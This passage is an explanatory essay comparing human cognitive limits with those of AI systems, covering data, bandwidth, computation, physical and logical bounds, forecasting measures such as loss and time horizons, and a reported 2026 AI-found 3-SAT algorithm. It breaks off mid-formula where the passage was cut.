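# Whether AI systems face fewer limits than humans, and what this means for forecasting their capabilities

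## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do things which normally take human intelligence, such as writing, translating, programming or proving theorems. People usually describe the progress of these systems by comparison with human beings: one program plays chess like a club player, another gets through an engineer's day of work. The comparison is handy, since everyone has some idea of what people can do, but it easily turns into an assumption that progress will slow or stop somewhere around the human mark. There is a short argument against that assumption, and it goes in four steps:

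1. Practical constraints shape human abilities. (A practical constraint is a limit that comes from resources, meaning time, computation, memory, communication, energy or data, and not from logic.)
2. AI systems escape some of these constraints.
3. So the human level need not be the level at which AI abilities stop.
4. So a forecaster who uses human performance as a yardstick may be in for a surprise.

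The claim about human abilities comes from cognitive science. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to three limits: a short life, which leaves well under a million hours for learning, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. The evidence is mostly theoretical. It shows that a trait such as fast learning makes sense under a given limit, but not that the limit produced the trait.

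Machines escape some of these limits, which is partly a plain fact of engineering, since anyone can copy a file. How much this helps them is harder to tell, though direct comparisons of people and machines offer some evidence. Griffiths does not conclude that machines will be better at everything. A machine with plenty of data may never become good at learning from small amounts of it, as a creature with little data must.

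Most of the dispute is about whether "need not stop" follows. Removing one limit achieves little if another takes effect at about the same level of capability. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computation to determine where progress levels off, and say that even a system far above people would not be omnipotent. Such theory can show that capabilities above the human level are possible, while training experiments can show whether current methods reach them, especially where improvement is open-ended (it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from).

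Whether anyone is surprised also depends on the forecaster. Someone who simply extends a line on a graph ignores the human level and so avoids this particular mistake, though not others. The relevant evidence is the historical record of how AI abilities have grown and what forecasters expected beforehand.

"Human level" is a loose phrase. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify the date because people can do more with better tools, so the human standard also changes. The range between the two levels is very wide, and a system can outperform the best expert on one task and do worse than an ordinary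 adult on another.

### How developers make and use a model

A current general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce the weights in stages rather than writing them by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages.

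Pretraining takes the most computation. Developers gather text, images and other material from across the internet and train the network to predict pieces of it. A language model usually predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. When the network makes errors, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes it as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. Since people wrote so much of the material, one might guess that pretraining cannot take a model beyond the level of its human sources.

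Reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt that guess. The base model produces attempts at a task, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good attempts and weakens whatever led to bad ones. Sometimes people judge the attempts, but for mathematics and programming a computer can often do it by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the code. The reward then depends on the result rather than on resemblance to human work, so the procedure has no built-in stopping point at human level.

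After training, a model can still use more or less computation on each answer. Reasoning models use more because they write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube". The reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before it settled on a coffee bean.

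Developers can also turn a model into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it work in a loop and use tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer for running programs. An agent can write code, run it, read any error messages and try again, with little or no human help.

A capability is a kind of task that a system can do to a stated standard under stated conditions, so "what the model can do" is incomplete without that standard and those conditions. A model may fail at a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it, without any change to its weights, when given a hundred intermediate steps, a calculator or a better-worded question.

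### How researchers measure progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare systems. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions at PhD level, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts on it by early 2026. The practice of measuring AI against humans is most visible in benchmarks, because the experts' score is a natural target. Two well-known faults of benchmarks are that they cannot register further gains once systems get nearly everything right, and that the questions may have leaked into the training data. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which good scores in controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

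Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and is also called log-perplexity. If a model gave the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss (in natural logarithms) would be 0.69; at one quarter it would be 1.39. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures on its own test set as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

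Loss has the advantage that it has no ceiling of 100% and makes no reference to people. But the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it covers only pretraining, and that scores also vary with the data and with how the software splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. Omitting later training matters because OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

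A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, its data or its training computation. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* the computation, *E* the loss that would remain however much computation one used, and *A* and *b* constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Suppose that *E* is 1 and that each tenfold increase in computation halves the remainder. A model with a loss of 1.8 then gives a forecast of 1.4 for ten times the computation and 1.2 for a hundred times. (The numbers are invented.)

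Such a forecast can be very accurate without showing what a model with a loss of 1.2 will be able to do. When OpenAI published its record, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. This is awkward for the argument about human limits, because people want to know what models will be able to do, and the measure that researchers can extrapolate best is far removed from that.

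Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. An algorithm that needs a third of the computation for the same result has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from better algorithms. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. The factor for algorithms is the least certain, and with a higher estimate that they also cite, sixfold a year, the product would be 22.5.

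An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, which means that o3 would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 110 minutes. According to the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this figure measures the difficulty of the task, and the AI system itself may need much more or much less time. The scale uses human working time as its unit and has no upper limit at human performance.

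### What "surprise" can mean

At least three quite different situations lead people to say that AI has surprised them, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A hypothetical program that transcribes old handwriting can illustrate all three.

Suppose the program misreads 32% of words in its first year, then 16%, 8%, 4% and 2% in the following years, while skilled archivists misread 5%. An archivist who dismissed the program in its first year and checked again three years later would be astonished to find it ahead. Yet its error rate halved every year, so anyone who plotted it on a logarithmic scale could have extended the line to predict the year it would pass the archivists. People would be surprised because few of them had extrapolated this smooth trend.

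Now suppose that the program's score on some test rises by two points a year for five years and then by twelve points in the sixth. Here the careful forecaster with the ruler is wrong as well. The trend has broken, and the program has made a capability jump: a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same period. The best way to state its size is in years of progress at the earlier pace, in this case six years in one. (Whether "emergent abilities", which are at or near chance level in smaller models and well above it in larger ones, are breaks of this kind is a matter of dispute.)

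OpenAI's loss figures plausibly show a break in trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

It is less clear what broke. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes, as a mundane default explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then two years of research paid off at once. The figures fit this reading fairly well. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone is about as large as the whole fall in the fitted line from 2022 to early 2026, and Mowshowitz observes that little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the flat stretch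 may be the anomaly. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

The break also doesn't appear in every measure. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broad indices of capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend while the loss figures departed from theirs. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Similarly, around the time reasoning models arrived, the research group Epoch AI saw progress speed up on three of its metrics but not on a fourth, which it built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A claim that "the trend broke" therefore needs to specify the measure.

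In the archive example, suppose an archivist who has used the program for a year asks it on a whim to date a letter from the handwriting alone, and it does so as well as a specialist. She finds that last year's version can do it too, so the ability existed before anyone tested for it. Neither a trend line nor a theory about breaks in trend lines would have revealed it. If the program's developers had not predicted it either, it was an unanticipated capability, which is one that the people responsible for a system had not predicted or tested for before it appeared.

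Real models behave in a closely similar way. Bengio and colleagues mention that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so those models must already have been able to do better with the right prompt. Because results depend on wording and examples, it is difficult, as Bengio and colleagues note, to show with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something. Wider testing reduces such surprises but doesn't eliminate them.

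### AI in December 2026

AI systems now far outperform most people, and sometimes everyone, at work that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues list among recent results hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch (many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs), a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. AI systems are weaker at work that requires judgment. In METR's autumn tests, models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports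 METR's central estimate, from a study of Anthropic, that capabilities are nonetheless advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

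## Human limits that machines do not share

Griffiths argues that three limits shaped human skills. If so, a machine that escapes one of them may also lack the matching skill, so counting the limits that machines escape isn't enough to forecast their capabilities.

### Time, computation and communication

Human lives are short, so people have to learn from little data. They had to learn to recognise a tiger from a few examples, because they would not have survived thousands of encounters. The length of a life also affects when learning is most useful, because information is more valuable the more often a person will use it. People therefore benefit from exploring early in life and exploiting what they know later, which Griffiths suggests is one way to understand childhood.

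A learner with little data has to rely on inductive bias, the machine-learning term for everything that influences a learner's conclusions other than the data. A gazelle that runs shortly after birth has a strong inductive bias, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error depends mostly on data. People have little control over how much data they get, so they need good biases. Developers can usually buy more data for a machine, and have often found this easier than engineering better biases.

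Griffiths gives two examples. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players in history, trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on over 400 billion tokens of text, which he equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech at 150 words a minute. That estimate counts each token as a word, but tokens are shorter than words on average. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) also reports that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, sampled from a pool of about 500 billion. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 2,900 years of speech. The newer Llama 3.1 trained on far more. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives a figure of 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 150,000 years of speech.

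Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts because their computation is limited. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and a computer can find the shortest solution, but a person would not recognise a plan in it. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They work in stages, such as completing one side, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. Go experts similarly find some AI moves alien because they can't identify the goal behind them. The program picks a move for a small expected advantage many turns later, and there may be no nearer goal.

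The theory behind this is rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much reasoning to do. An ideal reasoner with limited resources chooses the computation *c* that maximises

max<sub>*a*</sub> *E*<sub>*c*</sub>[*u*(*a*)] − cost(*c*)

where the first term is the expected value of the best available action *a*, judged by the estimates that *c* produces. Another minute of thought about a chess move is worth it only if the likely improvement exceeds the value of that minute later in the game. With free computation the cost term disappears, and one can simply plan all the way to the end. Nobody has free computation, of course. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps much as people do, partly no doubt because they learned from human text, but also because they can do only so much work on each token. Griffiths's account would lead one to expect this.

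Limits on how people can share what they know explain culture. A person's knowledge is lost when they die unless they have passed it on. Language, teaching, writing and scientific journals all carry some of what one person has learned to others. Griffiths compares the process to an algorithm called a particle filter. Each person holds one hypothesis about the world, and the next generation chooses whom to learn from, preferring people whose hypotheses explained the evidence well. Over time the population's beliefs approach the ideal statistical answer, though no member could have computed it alone. Human societies therefore get around the individual's limits to a considerable extent, and a comparison of one machine with one person leaves this out.

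### Ten bits per second

How narrow is the channel through which people take in information and act on it? Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, went through measurements from most of a century and arrived at about 10 bits per second. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

The awkward part is deciding what to count, because an observer can record a finger movement as finely as the instruments allow. Zheng and Meister get around this by fixing a task. A typist who strikes a different key has done something different, but one who holds the right key down a millisecond longer has not. The information in a second of behaviour is then

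*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *H*(*A*) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty left over once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For faultless work the second term is zero. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Hence 10 bits per second. Most people are slower: The New York Times (2024) mentions a Finnish study in which the average was 51 words a minute, which works out at about 4 bits per second.

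People take in information slowly even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player inspects the cube before putting on a blindfold and solving it, so perception can be timed separately. A recent record holder needed 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, or roughly 2<sup>65</sup>, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes reached 4.9 bits per second.

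Human senses take in information far faster than people can act on it. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Meister, in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, calls for neuroscientists to pay more attention to the ratio of sensory input to behavioral output, which is roughly 100 million to one.

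The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 to about 50, with reading and object recognition near the top. Their figure for speech, 39, is probably too high, because *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to predict each word from its context and estimated only 13 for conversational English. Estimates for the senses also vary. *The restless brain* puts the eye's output at a million bits per second, while Zheng and Meister put it at up to 100 million.

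The more serious dispute is about what the measure leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would raise the rate enormously, although he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister grants that the measured activities involved mostly conscious processing, but knows of no case in which unconscious processing demonstrably beat the limit. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, thinks the number describes only the top level of control. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, and the hands, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the head.

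This affects whether better equipment could remove the limit. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brain and computer. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would use it at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone can already handle. Jiang also expects diminishing returns, but only after real gains, especially for people whose natural channels are damaged.

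The ratio of 100 million compares a sensor's capacity with how much of it a task uses, so it does not measure how much faster machines are. Computers show the same kind of gap. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister mention, reduces an image of 1.2 million bits to a 10-bit label. A fairer comparison measures the machine's output in the same way as the typist's. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce about 77 words, or 385 characters, each second. That is about 385 bits, or the output of some 40 typists. The larger difference is probably in parallel work. People pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. An AI company can run 1,000 copies of a model at the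 same time.

Combining the rate with Griffiths's upper limit on a lifetime gives a striking sum:

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 bits = 36 billion bits = 4.5 gigabytes

Even this estimate is generous, because a million hours is 114 years without sleep. Eighty years of sixteen-hour days come to about 2.1 gigabytes. At one bit per character, the training text of Llama 3.1 comes to about 7.5 terabytes, or 1,700 times the million-hour estimate. Both human figures are too low if people absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister doubt that they do, and cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but learning that orientations cover 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is one statistic in one species, so it hardly settles how much people absorb unconsciously.

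### Six digital advantages

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computation. The list mixes advantages that already exist with ones that are still possibilities, often within the same item.

| Advantage | What today's systems show | What is possible in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models take in several books in seconds | Equally fast interaction with the physical world, through suitable sensors and machinery |
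| Processing speed | More computation buys longer reasoning or more attempts in parallel | Much faster thought on any problem, though perhaps with diminishing returns |
| Memory | Models have memorised large parts of the internet | Far larger and faster working memory |
| Moving between computers | The same model runs on any sufficiently powerful computer | A system that moves in mid-task, or spreads itself over dissimilar machines |
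| Exact copying | Operators run many identical copies and can save their state | Large populations that start, stop and resume as needed, with no loss |
| Sharing experience | Processors in a training run pool what they learn | Working systems that continuously learn from one another's experience |

It is easy to exaggerate how much faster machines are than humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a computer's clock, which ticks about two billion times a second, or roughly ten million times faster. But a model needs an enormous number of operations to produce one word, so its speed advantage in producing finished text is closer to tens of times than to millions.

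AI models' memory has improved quickly. GPT-3 could work with 2,048 tokens at once, about 1,600 words, while today's models can work with several books. A model still loses this text when the session ends unless some software stores it.

The least disputable advantage of AI systems is that they can be copied. Once a developer has trained one capable system, running a second requires only more hardware, whereas every human expert has to be educated separately. But the copies share blind spots, so a thousand of them are worse at catching each other's mistakes than a thousand people with different educations.

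AI systems can so far share experience only in part. During training, many processors work on different data and average the resulting adjustments to the weights, which no group of people can do with their brains. After release, the weights usually stay fixed, and what one copy works out reaches the others through written notes or a later round of training. Genewein and colleagues add that recordings of someone else's behaviour are not always enough for learning to make decisions. For instance, drivers brake because they see a hazard, but a system that only imitates them may come to treat its own braking as evidence of a hazard.

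### Where people have the advantage

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a competition to train models with child-sized data, puts children's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or under 100 million by the age of 12. Speaking 100 million words without a break would take about fifteen months, while speaking Llama's training data would take 150,000 years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a total of about 350 million words for people of college age.

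*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares children's exposure to language with that of a small model, which preferred grammatical to ungrammatical sentences 74% of the time after training on about 230 billion words. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child encounters, but the comparison is only illustrative, because children can also see and touch the world and learn from people who answer them.

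Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, tested part of the idea that children just get better data than language models. He trained GPT-2-type models on 24 million words of speech to children and compared them with parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age *t* as *t*<sup>κ</sup>. If κ is 1, every hour of experience counts equally, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3 for children but stayed around 1 for the language models. With a κ of 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000, so a word with odds of 1 to 1,000 at twelve months has odds of about 2 to 1 at twenty-four.

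Children get better at learning as they go, but these models did not, even on similar words. Frank suggests faster mental processing and "learning to learn" as causes, but his evidence is a statistical fit, which can't distinguish between them. It also concerns small models under standard pretraining. A large model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 did this with 10 to 100 examples and no change to its weights, but it first needed training on 300 billion tokens.

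Griffiths notes in the machines' defence that evolution may have given people the equivalent of pretraining, so a child doesn't really start from nothing. The size of the genome limits how much a child can inherit this way. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if every base in human DNA independently shaped the brain, the inheritance would come to about 0.8 gigabytes. Evolution may have needed vast numbers of lives to find this information, but its small size suggests that good inductive biases need not be large. Researchers in metalearning try to find such biases by machine. In an inner loop, they train a system to learn many separate tasks from little data each, and in an outer loop, they adjust its starting point so that the inner learning goes faster.

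The other human strength is energy efficiency. The brain runs on about 20 watts, as Carlsmith notes. If an AI chip draws 700 watts, a training run on 100,000 of them uses 70 megawatts, as much as 3.5 million brains. At the level of components, *Brain activity and cognition* cites a figure of about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules for each bit of visual information in blowflies, much less than computers of the time used. But the energy for a training run is used once for all copies of the model, while each person has to be raised separately. The comparison therefore depends on how much people use the model.

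### Whether a narrow channel makes for deeper thought

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, thinks the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence is a ratio, which he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

One comparison divides the number of operations a system performs per second by the number of bits it can communicate per second. For a desktop computer, 10 billion operations and a billion bits give a ratio of 10. For a person, the ratio is 10<sup>16</sup>, assuming 100 bits and 10<sup>18</sup> operations, an estimate of what simulating a brain would require. On these figures, people can communicate far less relative to what they compute than computers can, so they need great control to convey any of their thinking.

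Because people can share so little of what they compute, each person has to keep a private model of the world and of everyone else in it. A short message can then convey a great deal. In Lawrence's example, a man comes home to a partner whose mother has been seriously ill, and without a word puts the kettle on for her favourite drink. She bursts into tears because she understands that he knows. Genewein and colleagues report a later version of the argument, in which limited bandwidth also forces people to form abstractions. On this view, machines with high bandwidth may never need to form abstractions, and so may never learn how.

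The idea that limited communication pushed humans towards abstraction is appealing, but there is little direct evidence for it. Scarce data and scarce computation would also favour abstraction, and since people have all three limits at once, it is hard to tell which was responsible. The ratio of computation to communication also depends on which channel one counts. Lawrence compares the raw capacity of a cable with the meaningful content of speech, but one could instead count the text a language model produces. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight for each token, and a token carries around 4 bits, so the ratio is close to 10<sup>11</sup>. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearer to Lawrence's figure for humans than to his figure for computers. Training also pushes models towards abstraction, because a model has to predict far more text than it could store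 word for word. Genewein and colleagues accept that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but consider it unclear whether that is enough.

### Fewer constraints or different ones

Machines face fewer constraints than humans in communication, because developers can copy a trained system exactly but nobody can copy a person. Machines are also limited by data and computation, but developers can raise those limits by spending more money, up to physical and economic bounds. Money can't give a person a larger brain or more years of childhood learning. However, current systems need far more text and power than people do to reach a comparable command of language.

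"Different constraints" is therefore the better description of the systems that exist. It also leads to better predictions, because it ties abilities to circumstances. Griffiths imagines a space probe that has to act on its own, with little power and a slow link to Earth. It would face most of the human limits, and he expects it to need the human skills. AI systems should likewise be furthest ahead of people where experience is easy to generate and many copies can work at once, as in Go, and have less of an advantage where data are scarce however much one spends, as in parts of cosmology. However, the need for so much data may come from present training methods rather than from digital machines as such. If researchers find a way to give a model the accelerating returns that Frank found in children, "fewer constraints" will become the more accurate description.

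## Limits that machines still face

Machines escape some of the limits set by human lifespan and skull size, but they still need materials and electricity, and some questions have answers that no computer could ever find. Some of these remaining limits are much firmer than others. Nobody expects to get around the speed of light, but a chip shortage may last only until someone builds another factory. The firmest limits are mostly far from anything today's systems do, and the ones that could slow AI in the next few years are fairly soft.

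### Physics

Genewein and colleagues name four physical bounds: the speed of light, Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound. Quantifying these bounds shows how far machines could improve before reaching them.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can exchange information. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best, so they need around 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so in principle a machine that wide could send a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain can.

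Landauer's principle concerns energy. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one. The lost uncertainty has to leave as heat, and the minimum cost is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for

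20 / (2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second.

If each arithmetic operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts could power 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at Landauer's minimum, several times the 10<sup>18</sup> that Lawrence assumed for simulating a brain. On the same assumption, a current chip that draws 700 watts and does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy per operation. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 every year, chips would reach the minimum in about 30 years. But the minimum applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy, though engineers have yet to build a practical one.

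The other two bounds are so remote that they hardly matter. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for one kilogram of mass (*mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h*, where *m* is the mass, *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant). The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold, at about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits for a one-kilogram object inside a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres.

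### What no program can compute

Logic sets limits that no amount of energy would remove. The best known is the halting problem. Suppose someone had a test that could tell, for any program, whether it would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite: it loops forever if the verdict is "stops", and stops if the verdict is "loops forever". Either verdict is wrong, so no such test can exist. (This rules out a test that works for *every* program. Programmers prove all the time that particular programs stop.)

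The halting problem also stands between us and the best possible artificial intelligence, which theorists can define quite precisely. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one measure, roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

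The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own rewards. *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

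Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. For example, if one hypothesis needs a program three bits longer than another, it starts with an eighth of the weight. If the longer one predicts each observation with certainty while the shorter one gives each a probability of one half, the two are equally probable after three observations. After ten, the longer one is 128 times as probable. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because learning something raises its expected reward exactly when the knowledge is likely to be useful later.

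AIXI is best on average, but a specialist can outperform it in any one environment. It also has to learn from evidence, so the theory sets a minimum on how much data any learner needs.

No machine can fully carry out Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by weighting all the programs that would have produced the observations so far. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell these from programs that are merely slow. Restricting the length and running time of the programs makes the method computable, but it still takes an impractical amount of computation. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of code, and a machine that tried 10<sup>15</sup> of them a second would need 40 million years.

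AIXI can't be built, but it is relevant to real agents mainly because it implies that the scale of intelligence has no natural break at the human level. People can't compute AIXI's answers either, unless the physicist Roger Penrose is right that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, also see pretraining as a rough approximation to the ideal predictor inside AIXI, which gives some reason to think that current methods could go far. They call the argument inconclusive and point to weaknesses in planning and in learning after training. Another objection is that the measure of intelligence averages performance over all computable worlds, which may be a poor guide to performance in ours.

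### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computers could solve many problems in principle, but only with an impossible amount of work. Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem. Its standard example is 3-SAT, which has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether all the conditions can be met at once. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but finding one by trying every combination can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, which is about a million for 20 variables and 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

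The class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps on the hardest inputs with *n* variables. If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the constant in the exponent, but could never bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

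Researchers built a large body of theory on ETH and a still stronger version, SETH. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on October 16, 2026, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both companies had the proof checked in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) drew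 attention to an even simpler one.

The new algorithms run in a time of

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

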